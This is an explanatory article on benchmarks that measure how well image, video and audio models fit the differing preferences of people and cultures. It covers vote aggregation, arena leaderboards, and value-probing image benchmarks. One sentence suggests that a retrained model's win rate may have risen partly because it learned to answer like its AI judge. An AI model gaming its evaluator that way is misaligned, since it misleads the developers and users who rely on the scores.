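# Benchmarks that measure how well multimodal models fit the preferences of different people

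## What a preference benchmark is, and what "diverse preferences" can mean

Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, to compare AI models. Most benchmarks have an answer key, but a preference benchmark instead uses people's judgements of which model outputs they like better. Developers of multimodal models, which take in or produce images, video and sound as well as text, rely on such tests because there is no answer key for which of two competent pictures is better.

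People disagree about pictures, often for good reasons. The organisers of *Multimodal Alignment for a Pluralistic Society*, a June 2026 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, warned that multimodal systems used worldwide often default to Western perspectives. Whether a benchmark can detect this kind of failure depends on how its designers define a preference and how they handle disagreement between raters.

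### One item, from prompt to score

Suppose two text-to-image models, which make images from written prompts, each receive the prompt "a wedding dinner". Picture A shows a long table with a white cloth, a bride in white, and her father standing to give a toast. Picture B shows guests sitting on the floor around shared dishes, a bride in red, and an older woman speaking. The prompt and the two pictures form one test case, called an item. Ten people, called raters, each cast a pairwise vote for the better picture. Six choose A and four choose B.

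The benchmark then needs a rule for combining the ten votes, which is called aggregation. Under the simplest rule, the majority, A wins and the item is labeled "A". After several hundred items, a model's score is the share of items it won.

Real datasets vary each of these parts. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes Pick-a-Pic as a set of over 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, two images and a label that may be a tie. The voters are users of a web page who write their own prompts. *Omni-Reward* (2025) adds a stated criterion to every item, so the rater chooses the better output for a particular purpose. In the wedding dinner example, the same ten people might split six to four on which picture feels more like a family occasion, but nine to one on which has the more convincing light.

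Designers can also average the votes instead of using the majority label. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators each compared 400 image pairs, and a model scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Under that rule, picture A scores 0.6 instead of 1. Large leaderboards usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model one strength score and predicts votes from the difference in scores. By December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had reduced 3.8 million votes to 37 such scores, each with a margin of error that shows how precisely the votes determine the score but not how much the voters disagreed.

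### What a six-to-four vote loses

The label "A" shows only which output won the vote, not by how much. Averaging the votes keeps the margin for each item, but averaging across items then loses it. A model could score 0.6 over ten items because each item split six to four in its favor, which would mean people disagreed about every output. It could also score 0.6 by winning six items unanimously and losing four unanimously, which would mean people agreed completely and the model did better on some prompts than others.

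Majority rule also discards information about who cast each vote. If the same four people are outvoted on every item, a model can win the whole benchmark without ever producing the picture those four wanted.

Strength of feeling is harder to recover, because a pairwise vote doesn't record it. Suppose the ten raters had scored each picture out of five. The six who prefer A give it 5 and give B 4, while the four who prefer B give it 4 and give A 1. A then averages 3.4 and B averages 4.0, so B scores higher even though it lost the vote. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks for this reason. The designers of such a benchmark model each juror's judgement separately and explicitly state the rule for combining them.

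Some raters would also have been happy with either picture. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5-Nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. For each prompt, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysian participants marked each answer acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking a single winner would have discarded answers that most raters accepted. But participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, roughly 80% of prompts would still have shown the same pattern. The 79% alone therefore doesn't show that acceptance follows cultural lines.

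Many image datasets remove items with close votes. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) collected 9 to 19 judgements per image pair and trained its automated scorer only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Annotators first had to match a reference set, labelled by 20 professional artists, on at least 16 of 20 pairs. *TIT-Score* (2025) used 15 annotators. An image wins with 10 votes, or with 75% of the decisive votes if at least eight people expressed a preference, so a nine-to-six split produces no winner. These rules make sense for someone who wants a dependable signal of image quality, but they remove items like the wedding dinner, which a benchmark of diverse preferences needs.

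*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critique of data-annotation practice, recommends keeping the distribution of labels, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This is easy in evaluation but harder in training. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project that collected judgements of street-scene images on several community-defined criteria, with a neutral option. The project then had to reduce these judgements to one label per pair because the method for tuning Stable Diffusion XL accepts only a winner and a loser.

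### Preferences, needs, values and knowledge

A vote records a preference, meaning what someone would choose from the options on offer, but not the reason for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's choices reflect impulse, fashion, social pressure and habit as well as their values, and that data on choices alone cannot separate these influences. For example, one rater may pick picture A because it resembles a magazine spread, and another because she believes a father should speak at his daughter's wedding.

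Only the second rater has expressed a value, a standing commitment that would also guide her choices about other pictures. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a list of preferences is an incomplete record of what they care about. A benchmark that claims to measure values would have to collect reasons or show that the same commitment predicts a person's votes across many different scenes. But nobody has a proven replacement for votes at scale, and Edelman and colleagues concede that the richer models of value they favour are still mostly theoretical. Most benchmarks therefore measure preferences.

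A need is different again, because it remains even when most people prefer an answer that doesn't meet it. Suppose a blind guest receives a photograph of the dinner and asks a vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, what is in it. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) distinguishes a description, which conveys what is visible, from a caption, which adds background such as a name, date or place. "Ana and Luis, married in Seville" is a fine caption, but it doesn't tell the blind guest who is standing or what is on the table. Nine out of ten sighted raters might still prefer it because it is short. The right test is whether the guest can answer questions about the scene from the text. Preferences matter once the answer is adequate, since one blind reader may want two sentences and another may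 want ten.

Cultural knowledge consists of facts about a culture, such as what people serve at weddings, what the bride often wears and who usually makes a speech. Many questions about such facts have correct answers. Chua and colleagues note that existing Malaysian benchmarks test models on these facts, and that a model could get them all right and still favour one dominant outlook. They cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% backed ethnic-based privileges for the Bumiputera majority and 48% backed equal treatment. A model can report that split correctly, but the split does not determine which answer a given young Malaysian would endorse. Similarly, a model that correctly reports that brides in some region usually wear red may still disappoint a couple there who want white.

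The wording of a preference question can make it partly a test of knowledge without anyone noticing. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 20 to 30 people from different demographic groups judge each of 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. Raters were asked how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it. Gaps between men and women, and between ethnic groups, were narrower on the question about others. That question partly tests what raters believe about other people, so a benchmark that asked only that would understate how much its own raters differ.

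### Three targets: Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism

Even with a clean measure of preference, designers have to decide what a model should do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues define three possible targets. They wrote the definitions for text models but argue that they also apply to images and audio. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) organises its survey of 70 works around the same three targets.

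Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public treats as acceptable. For a prompt *x*, let *W(x)* be the set of reasonable answers, which are those supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence or those that a significant part of the population would agree with. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers *W(x)*. For the wedding dinner, designers would find out which kinds of dinner people consider reasonable depictions, then check a set of the model's pictures for them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage, the fraction of endorsed kinds that the model shows, and validity, the fraction of shown kinds that people endorse. If people endorse four kinds of dinner and the model shows three of them plus two others, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Without the validity measure, a model could raise its score by producing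 oddities.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as a named population does. Ten raters cannot stand for a population, but if they could, 100 separate requests for "a wedding dinner" should yield about 60 pictures like A and 40 like B. A distance measure would show how far the model's pictures were from that split. The target is undefined until the designers name the population. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching a population will often repeat its common opinions, including harmful ones.

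Steerable pluralism means that a model can take on a stated perspective when asked. Here the benchmark would add a condition, such as "the family eats on the floor and the bride's grandmother gives the speech". Raters familiar with such dinners would judge whether the picture is faithful to the condition, since the model might change the picture but produce a cliché.

Current image models can fail this test badly. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that match a stereotype and requests that contradict it. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's default pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of the matching requests and 54% of the contradicting ones, as labelled by an AI model. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time. The percentages describe hard cases rather than everyday use, because the scenes were deliberately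 chosen for their stereotyped defaults.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In the table's hypothetical population, 60% of people prefer pictures like A, 40% prefer pictures like B, and both groups consider either kind reasonable.

| What the model does | Overton | Distributional | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns one picture like A and one like B, whatever the user adds | Pass | Fail: the shares are 50 to 50 | Fail |
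| Returns a single picture, like A six times in ten, whatever the user adds | Fail: each user sees one kind | Pass | Fail |
| Returns a picture like A unless the user asks for one like B | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Sorensen and colleagues accept that no single model may be able to meet all three definitions, and results from text models suggest that the definitions do conflict. They found that Gemma 7B's answers to opinion questions were further from those of US respondents after alignment training (a distance of 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match) than before it (0.36). Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret such losses more favorably. In their analysis, alignment removes poor answers and combines several of the rest into one longer response, so a model matches a population's proportions less closely but each reply covers more views.

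### What a picture has to settle

An image model has no easy equivalent of that longer response. A paragraph can mention three wedding customs in turn, but a picture of one dinner can show only one of them. A writer can also leave out details that an image has to include. "Dinner followed the speeches" names no speaker, but a picture of the speeches has to show someone standing, in particular clothes, facing a particular direction.

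Hutchinson and colleagues list what prompts leave open in this way: clothing, lighting, objects the scene implies, visual style, camera position and which way people face. Few of these choices are neutral. For example, film-makers use low camera angles to make a subject look powerful, so the height of the viewpoint in picture A affects how the father comes across.

When a prompt leaves out details, models tend to fill them in the same way each time. Dai and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 for a bride in her wedding dress next to the groom at an open-air ceremony. All four produced a white couple, though the prompt did not mention race. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image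 and GPT Image 1.5 both have strong gender and skin-tone defaults for prompts as bare as "a person", but that these defaults differ between the two models.

Hutchinson and colleagues see two ways for a model to handle an open prompt. It can keep the picture vague, with blurred backgrounds or figures who face away, or it can return a varied set of pictures. If a benchmark item shows only one picture per model, raters can't judge whether the model covers the range of reasonable images, so a test of Overton pluralism in images needs sets or repeated samples.

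All this detail makes a single vote hard to interpret. Pictures A and B differ in seating, dress, food and speaker, so the six people who chose A may have responded to any of these. Wu and Bodhwani warn against confusing the people an image depicts with the people whose judgements define success. If picture B shows a family from a region where none of the ten raters has lived, the vote measures only how that family's dinner looks to outsiders.

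## What current multimodal benchmarks miss

Existing benchmarks can fall short in comprehensiveness, objectivity or accuracy. A benchmark is comprehensive if its items cover the tasks, media, people and situations a model will encounter. It is objective if different judges or test builders would get much the same result. It is accurate if people actually prefer the outputs of models that score higher.

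A preference benchmark can't be objective in the way a thermometer is, because preferences belong to particular people. But its designers can state whose preferences the score represents and check how much the score changes when other people judge.

### Comprehensiveness: tasks and media

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys models that take in images, video or sound and mostly answer in text. It sorts benchmarks into six kinds: general knowledge, hallucination (statements that the image doesn't support), safety, conversation, reward model quality, and alignment with human preference. Only the last kind is directly about what people like. Of the benchmarks the survey names in that category, only MM-AlignBench includes images, while AlpacaEval-V2 and Arena-Hard are text-only.

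Yu and colleagues find that most studies test their methods in a few areas, such as hallucination, conversation or safety. Of the 19 training datasets in their survey's table, nine deal only with hallucination, and human annotators labelled just four of the 19. In much of this work, "human preference" has therefore meant a preference for answers without mistakes, which nearly everyone shares.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *OmniAlign-V*, built MM-AlignBench because they found earlier tests repetitive and too simple. They selected 2,000 natural images and 1,000 infographics and had GPT-4o write questions about them. Human experts then filtered and refined the results, leaving 252 items. In one item, the model must speak as the character in the picture and give a team a pep talk. In another, it must say what vehicles would need in order to cross the landscape shown.

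GPT-4o scores a vision-language model by comparing the model's answer with one written by Claude 3 Sonnet and giving one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The win rate is the share of items judged better or much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest win rate, 84.9%, and Idefics3-8B the lowest, 2.7%. GPT-4o, judging its own answers, won 205 of 252 items, or 81.3%. A second score averages points across items: 100 for much better, 50 for better, 0 for a tie, −50 for worse and −100 for much worse. GPT-4o averaged +49.0.

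Zhao and colleagues describe the benchmark as human-annotated, but this is true only of the questions, which GPT-4o drafted and a group of experts approved. GPT-4o, not people, judges the answers, so the score reflects GPT-4o's judgments and can't show how preferences differ between groups of people.

Benchmarks cover sound even less. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 recent models, about a quarter of which can produce audio. Yet in late November 2026, the menu of the voting site Arena (formerly LMArena) listed leaderboards for reading images and documents and for making and editing images and video, but none for audio or speech. A separate site, TTS Arena, collects pairwise votes on synthetic speech. According to its *Ranking* page, the site counts a vote only if the two voices read a controlled prompt from its own pool. Votes on which voice people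 would rather hear reading a set line don't show how they want a spoken assistant to behave in a conversation.

Benchmarks cover preferences better for video generation, where Arena ranks models by public vote, than for models that watch video and answer in text. The tests for the latter in the survey by Yu and colleagues mostly check facts. For example, MVBench tests understanding of time, and VideoHallucer tests for invented content. The survey describes alignment work across all media as being at an early stage. Its main example, align-anything-200k, is a dataset of text, images, audio and video with too little data in each medium to cover many tasks.

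### Objectivity: who votes, and who builds the test

Open voting sites use public votes instead of an AI judge. On a site for vision-language models, a visitor uploads a picture, asks a question about it and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and the site then reveals the models' names.

An early site of this kind gathered 8,076 votes on more than 20 vision-language models in 102 days. *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its users chatted most about entertainment images, largely from games, films and television. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released a much larger collection of 230,000 conversations with vision-language models, held on Chatbot Arena, which became LMArena, between February and September 2024.

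The dataset's preference data consists of 30,000 conversations from 14,031 users in 90 languages, comparing 17 models. The often-quoted figures of 73,000 users and 138 languages describe its other 200,000 conversations, which are ordinary chats without votes. The preference data is still a lot of evidence, and it comes from tasks that users chose themselves. They asked about homework, diagrams and handwriting, and wanted jokes explained. A small team writing test questions would have trouble predicting that mixture.

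The sites have also grown quickly. In June 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, used 17,429 votes to rank nine vision-language models. By 13 March 2026, the vision board of Arena (2026) had 694,202 votes on 102 models. That ranking is out of date because the site has since added newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The text-to-image board had reached 4,269,684 votes on LMArena in January. On 29 November 2026, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led its art category with 1,422 points, four more than GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at its medium setting.

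Developers care about leaderboard rankings. Microsoft AI put its model's rank in the headline of its August 2026 announcement, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*. Some companies have also tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result, which raises a separate question about how reliable the rankings are.

Much less is known about the voters. Chatbot Arena required no registration, so Chou and colleagues inferred who its users were from their languages and questions. They think most were in North America, Europe and East Asia and worked in science or technology. Without records of voters' age, country or disability, nobody can tell whether a six-to-four split on an item reflects disagreement between two groups or within every group. LMArena argues that anonymous battles, changing prompts and rotating users reduce bias and reflect diverse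 uses. Hiding the models' names does stop people from voting for a brand, but visitors to a website are not a sample of any population, and more votes only give a more precise estimate of what such visitors like.

The voters also supply the test items, so gaps among the voters become gaps in the test. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that medical questions, geographical uses such as maps, and help for people who can't see well are underrepresented. Each conversation could include only one image, according to the supplement to *VisionArena* (2025). Before releasing the data, the team used automatic tools to remove content with human faces or identifying details, which protects privacy but removes most pictures of family life.

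Model rankings based on the same set of votes differ by language. This table gives the places of four of the 17 vision-language models that Chou and colleagues ranked.

| Model | Overall | English | Chinese | Russian | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| InternVL2-26B | 9 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

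InternVL2-26B's rank differs by ten places between Chinese and Russian. Different tastes may not be the reason, because the model may write better Chinese than Russian, and speakers of the two languages may ask for different things. The overall ranking, which is close to the English one, would still mislead a Russian speaker choosing between the top three models.

A model's rating can also shift because the site's operators change the mix of people and prompts, even if the model stays the same. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats. Since March it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. The site discards a battle if the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps has a winner.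 The operators found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. They now correct for both effects on the vision board. In October the image boards began to include battles from sessions with AI agents.

#### A Chinese audience

Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built *FlagEval-Arena*, a voting site for people whom Chatbot Arena rarely reached. They launched it in September 2024, promoted it on the Chinese platforms WeChat and Douyin, and offered starter prompts for people new to AI. It collects votes on text models, vision-language models, text-to-image models and video generators, but for video, voters only see clips made in advance from a fixed list of prompts.

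The clearest findings concern text. In a sample of about 2,000 text prompts, 68% sought information, 13% asked for writing and only 8% involved programming. Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English at the time, did not make the top group. Early on, these users strongly preferred fast models over slower reasoning models, so Zheng and colleagues set up a separate mode for visitors willing to wait. Waiting time affects how much people like a model, but a benchmark that shows raters finished answers side by side doesn't measure it.

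Ties and "both bad" votes made up 15% of FlagEval's total, against 36% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of this difference to their voting buttons, which let people say that one answer was only slightly better. Chatbot Arena's own Chinese-language category also placed Claude 3.5 lower, so FlagEval's ranking may reflect the language and its typical questions rather than its visitors' particular preferences. To separate differences in preference from these other causes, researchers would have to show both groups the same outputs with the same buttons.

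#### The effect of the test builder

Even with the same judge, the choice of questions can change which model scores higher. Lu and colleagues also made an automatic benchmark, WildVision-Bench, from 500 of their users' questions. Like MM-AlignBench, it is meant to measure human preference and has GPT-4o compare each answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues tested two vision-language models on both benchmarks. On MM-AlignBench, their own model, a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on InternLM2.5-7B and trained on their OmniAlign-V data, won 57.1% of comparisons and InternVL2-8B won 31.4%. On WildVision-Bench, their model won 29.6% and InternVL2-8B won 48.6%.

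MM-AlignBench and the training data come from the same team and contain the same sorts of open-ended and creative questions. The team argues that WildVision-Bench is the incomplete test because it lacks creative tasks, and this may be right. But a buyer who saw only one benchmark's scores could not tell that the models' ranking depended on what its designers considered a good question.

### Accuracy: does the score track what people prefer?

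Scores from voting sites reflect the average visitor's preferences fairly well. Chou and colleagues had four PhD students judge battles in English, and ratings computed from their labels had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings computed from users' votes, where 1 is a perfect match. On 100 battles, excluding ties, users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Lu and colleagues found similar agreement, 72.5%, between users and two experts. But PhD students are close to the kind of user that Chatbot Arena already attracts, so we can infer little about anyone else from their agreement.

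Voting is also slow. A new model may need days or weeks to collect enough votes, so both teams made 500-item automatic versions that developers can run cheaply. WildVision-Bench ranks models in nearly the same order as voters on the WildVision site do, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Chou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between their VisionArena-Bench and Chatbot Arena's ranking of 16 vision-language models. WildVision-Bench's correlation with that ranking was 0.80. It therefore matched its own site's voters more closely than Chatbot Arena's, though the two comparisons also covered different models and dates.

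One low-cost benchmark, drawn from a dataset that covers 138 languages, includes only single-turn English conversations because its creators could not check the quality of prompts in other languages. Ranking models correctly is also easier than predicting a person's choice. On WildVision votes with a clear winner, GPT-4V picked the voter's favourite 78% of the time. That is enough to rank models, but it still disagreed with the voter about one time in five.

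Votes also depend on style. Chou and colleagues added style features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's ratings to estimate how much length and formatting help an answer, apart from the strength of the model that wrote it. Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.46 for captions and 0.19 for homework. They suggest that length matters more for captions because both answers are more often adequate, so people may fall back on style to choose between them. Only 11% of votes on captions marked both answers as bad, compared with 31% for homework. After the adjustment, InternVL2 and Reka Flash, which wrote unusually long answers, dropped in the ranking.

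Whether to make that adjustment depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know which model perceives images more accurately should remove the effect of length. A preference benchmark has less reason to, since liking fuller captions is itself a preference. The problem for such a benchmark is that the statistical model estimates a single effect of length for everyone who asks for a caption. Some of those people wanted only two sentences, and neither the raw ranking nor the adjusted one shows which model would suit them.

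#### Tests of knowledge

Some developers use tests with an answer key instead. The best-known tests of cultural differences for vision-language models include CulturalVQA, ALM-bench and GIMMICK, which ask about the food, customs and objects of many countries and compare the replies with reference answers. Suppose an item shows a wedding table and asks for the name of a dish. Two models name it correctly, then one adds a recipe and the other explains who serves it to whom. Both get full marks, so the scores don't show whether people from that country would prefer the second answer nine to one or split evenly.

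Scores on more general exams suggest that a model's knowledge can be a poor predictor of how much people prefer it. In Lu and colleagues' table, CogVLM scored 32.1 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and InstructBLIP scored 30.6. But voters rated CogVLM 154 points higher, so under the site's formula it would be expected to win 71% of battles. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4V on the exam, 59.4 to 56.8, but ranked below it in the vote.

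Zhao and colleagues saw a larger gap after retraining a LLaVA model built on InternLM2.5-7B. Its MMMU score rose from 42.6 to 43.3, while its win rate on MM-AlignBench rose from 3.6% to 50.0%. Some of the increase in win rate may have come from the model learning to answer like the judge, since GPT-4o wrote many of the training answers and also judged the responses. Neither comparison tested cultural knowledge, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

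Preference tests for text models can't reliably replace multimodal ones either. When the same team trained a LLaVA model on better text-only examples, the model's win rate against GPT-3.5 on the text benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 31.7% to 72.9%, but its win rate on WildVision-Bench, whose questions include images, fell from 18.4% to 16.8%.

Knowledge tests catch factual errors that votes can miss. A voter who has never seen a dish may choose a fluent answer that gives it the wrong name, and Chou and colleagues warn that their votes measure preference rather than factual accuracy. Answer keys are also easy to reuse, and they can cover countries where a voting site has few visitors. A benchmark designer could run the knowledge test first, then collect votes only on the answers that pass, from people who have eaten that kind of meal.

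## Building prompts and images that reveal differences in values

Even with the right voters, a benchmark item can reveal a difference in values only if its prompt leaves the relevant choice open. For example, if the prompt is "a father giving the toast at his daughter's wedding dinner", every image that follows the prompt will show a man speaking, so the votes can't show who people think should speak.

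The pictures can also spoil an item. If two wedding scenes are meant to differ only in who speaks, any other difference makes a vote between them hard to interpret. And if one picture contains a flag or a written slogan, a model may use it to pick the expected answer without understanding the scene.

Designers can select items that people have already disagreed about, as Rastogi and colleagues did for their safety dataset, DIVE. They can also build new items by controlling the pictures, the prompt or the setting around a person.

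### Pictures that differ in one respect

*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can recognise a country's typical values in pictures. Its questions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their attitudes. The model receives a country's name, a survey question and two pictures that represent opposite answers, but it does not see the answers in words. It must choose the picture that better matches the country's values.

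When a question had more than two possible answers, the team kept only the first and the last. Three AI agents and an image generator then turned these two answers into pictures. One agent, the planner, designed a single scene that could suit either answer. It listed which details had to stay fixed, which could change, and which risks to avoid, such as readable text. The image generator drew a neutral version of the scene.

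The editor writes two sets of instructions for changing the neutral picture, one for each answer, and keeps the changes as small as possible. For a question about family responsibility, the pictures differ in whether a child does chores such as feeding the dog. For a question about control over one's life, one picture shows a person steering a boat through the waves, and the other shows the person turning a useless wheel on a stranded boat.

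The critic compares both results with the neutral picture. It can accept the pair, request a new drawing, ask for different edits or send the question back to the planner. For a question about whether science matters in daily life, it rejected the first pair because the images didn't express the two answers clearly, and the second because it contained readable text. It accepted the third pair.

Human reviewers made the final selection. Each picture could earn 0 to 2 points for how well it fit its answer, and each pair could earn 0 to 2 points for how well its pictures matched in every other respect, plus one point if it contained no obvious giveaway. To enter the benchmark, a pair needed at least 3 of the 4 points for fit and full marks for everything else. One picture could therefore illustrate its answer only partially.

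Of 290 candidate questions, 224 remained. Each has two pairs of pictures, one from GPT-5.4 mini and GPT Image 2, the other from Gemini 3 Flash and Nano Banana 2. Editing a shared picture was worthwhile because it made the two pictures in a pair match better. When the GPT tools drew them separately from a common plan, AI judges gave the pairs an average of 1.18 out of 2 for matching, compared with 1.98 with the editor and critic. With the editor and critic, the pictures fit their answers slightly less well, and the cost per pair doubled from 11 to 22 cents.

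#### Misreading a picture or misjudging a country

Wang and colleagues tested six models on 13 countries. On average, the models chose the right answer out of two 72.8% of the time when the answers were text and 62.6% when they were pictures. Guessing would give about 50%. With pictures, Gemini 3 Flash did best (70.2%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst (56.7%). Accuracy was highest for the United States (68.8%) and lowest for Mexico (58.1%). Countries that were hard with text also tended to be hard with pictures, which suggests that the models contain less information about some countries than others.

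A model could fail the picture version because it misreads the pictures or because it misjudges the country. To separate these causes, the team ran another test that left out the country and asked models to match the two pictures to the two written answers. Models matched them correctly 86.5% of the time. When the team recalculated the main results using only questions whose pictures the model had matched correctly, accuracy was still lower with pictures (64.9%) than with text (72.6%). The difference ranged from 1.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini to 11.1 for Mistral Small 3.2.

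Misreading therefore seems to explain only part of the fall. But the matching test is easier than the main task, in which the model has to infer the contrast without written answers as a guide. A model might match a tense-looking couple to the word "agree" when given that word, but fail to infer what the couple stands for without it. Asking models to describe the contrast in their own words would be a stricter control.

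One of the examples suggests another possible cause. Asked whether people in Brazil think a wife's higher income causes problems, Gemma 3 27B chose "disagree" in the text version. In the picture version, it chose the unhappy couple and cited their visible discomfort as the reason. The drama of the scene may have changed the model's answer about Brazil.

### Prompts that leave the choice open

A text-to-image model's value leanings have to be measured from its images, because it has no answers to choose between. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built VisionValueBench to do this with value-neutral prompts. These prompts describe situations in which values matter but don't say how people act on them. One example is "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". The teacher might lecture while students raise their hands, or might lean towards a student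 and listen. If a model nearly always draws the listening teacher, it has a leaning towards equality that didn't come from the prompt.

The prompts cover the six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. An AI model converted 2,953 text questions about these dimensions into prompts that describe scenes. Two other models flagged prompts whose wording already implied one side of a dimension. For example, "A person indulging in their favorite dessert" rules out restraint. People checked the flags, and the team removed 180 prompts this way. It tested 960 of the rest, 160 for each dimension.

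A prompt that is neutral on one dimension may not be neutral on another. The prompt "A person at the vacation destination they chose" leaves open whether the choice was personal or shared with a group. But vacations are for enjoyment, and all 36 pictures that the main systems generated for this prompt counted as indulgent. Lyu and colleagues therefore scored each picture only on the dimension its prompt was written for.

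They also varied the language of the prompt separately from the country it names, since users might expect either to change a picture's values. For example, an English prompt may end with "Set the scene in China", and a Chinese prompt may name no country. The full design has 14 combinations of four languages and four countries, including prompts with no country. They tested all six systems on the six combinations that pair English or Chinese with no country, the United States or China.

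#### From evidence to a score

Three AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, propose visible evidence in each picture for either side of a dimension, such as a teacher leaning towards a student who is speaking. Each model then checks all the proposals for whether the evidence is really in the picture and whether it supports that value in this situation. A side counts as supported if at least two of the three models accept some evidence for it, so a picture can support one side, both or neither.

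In a cheaper version, the models list possible evidence from the prompt alone and reuse the list for every picture. This version misses any evidence that is not on the list.

The score for a dimension is

S = (A − B) / (A + B + both)

where A and B are the numbers of pictures that support only one side, and "both" is the number that support both. A score of +1 means that every picture with evidence supports only side A, and −1 means that every such picture supports only side B.

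For uncertainty avoidance, the team judged 944 pictures from MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. Of these, 269 showed only a need for certainty, 316 showed only tolerance of ambiguity, 138 showed both and 221 showed neither. The score is (269 − 316) / (269 + 316 + 138) = −47/723 ≈ −0.065. It is close to zero because the first two groups nearly cancel out, even though 585 pictures showed only one of the two attitudes. The formula leaves out the 221 pictures that showed neither.

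The table gives the range of scores across Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, HiDream-O1, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. These scores come from the version in which the judges propose evidence from each picture.

| Dimension | Side A (positive) | Side B (negative) | Scores of the six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Acceptance of unequal authority | Equal standing | −0.79 to −0.60 |
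| Individualism | Personal autonomy | Duty to one's group | −0.02 to 0.34 |
| Achievement | Achievement and competition | Care and quality of life | −0.21 to −0.06 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Need for certainty | Tolerance of ambiguity | −0.07 to 0.28 |
| Long-term orientation | Perseverance and adaptation | Quick returns and tradition | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Indulgence | Free enjoyment | Restraint by norms and duties | 0.53 to 0.80 |

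All six systems lean strongly towards equality, long-term thinking and enjoyment, and much less strongly towards care and individual autonomy. On uncertainty avoidance, four of the six change direction when the judges use the cheaper method, so that result is unreliable.

Changing the prompt from English to Chinese, with no country named, did not reverse any system's direction on any dimension. Naming a country had a larger effect. With English prompts, changing the setting from the United States to China raised power distance scores by 0.31 on average and lowered individualism scores by 0.22. Because the power distance scores started so low, the pictures still mostly showed people as equals.

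These results describe whole products, which may rewrite a prompt before generating an image. One prompt described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and a personal plan. HiDream's prompt refiner rewrote it to describe someone standing joyfully on a mountain summit, with no mention of the family.

#### How far the automatic labels match people's

Lyu and colleagues report 82.92% agreement between their automatic labels and human reviewers. Five students from their laboratory judged whether each of 20 pictures supported each of the 12 sides, which gave 240 labels. The check was small, and none of the pictures came from GPT-Image-2 or MAI-Image-2.6-Flash.

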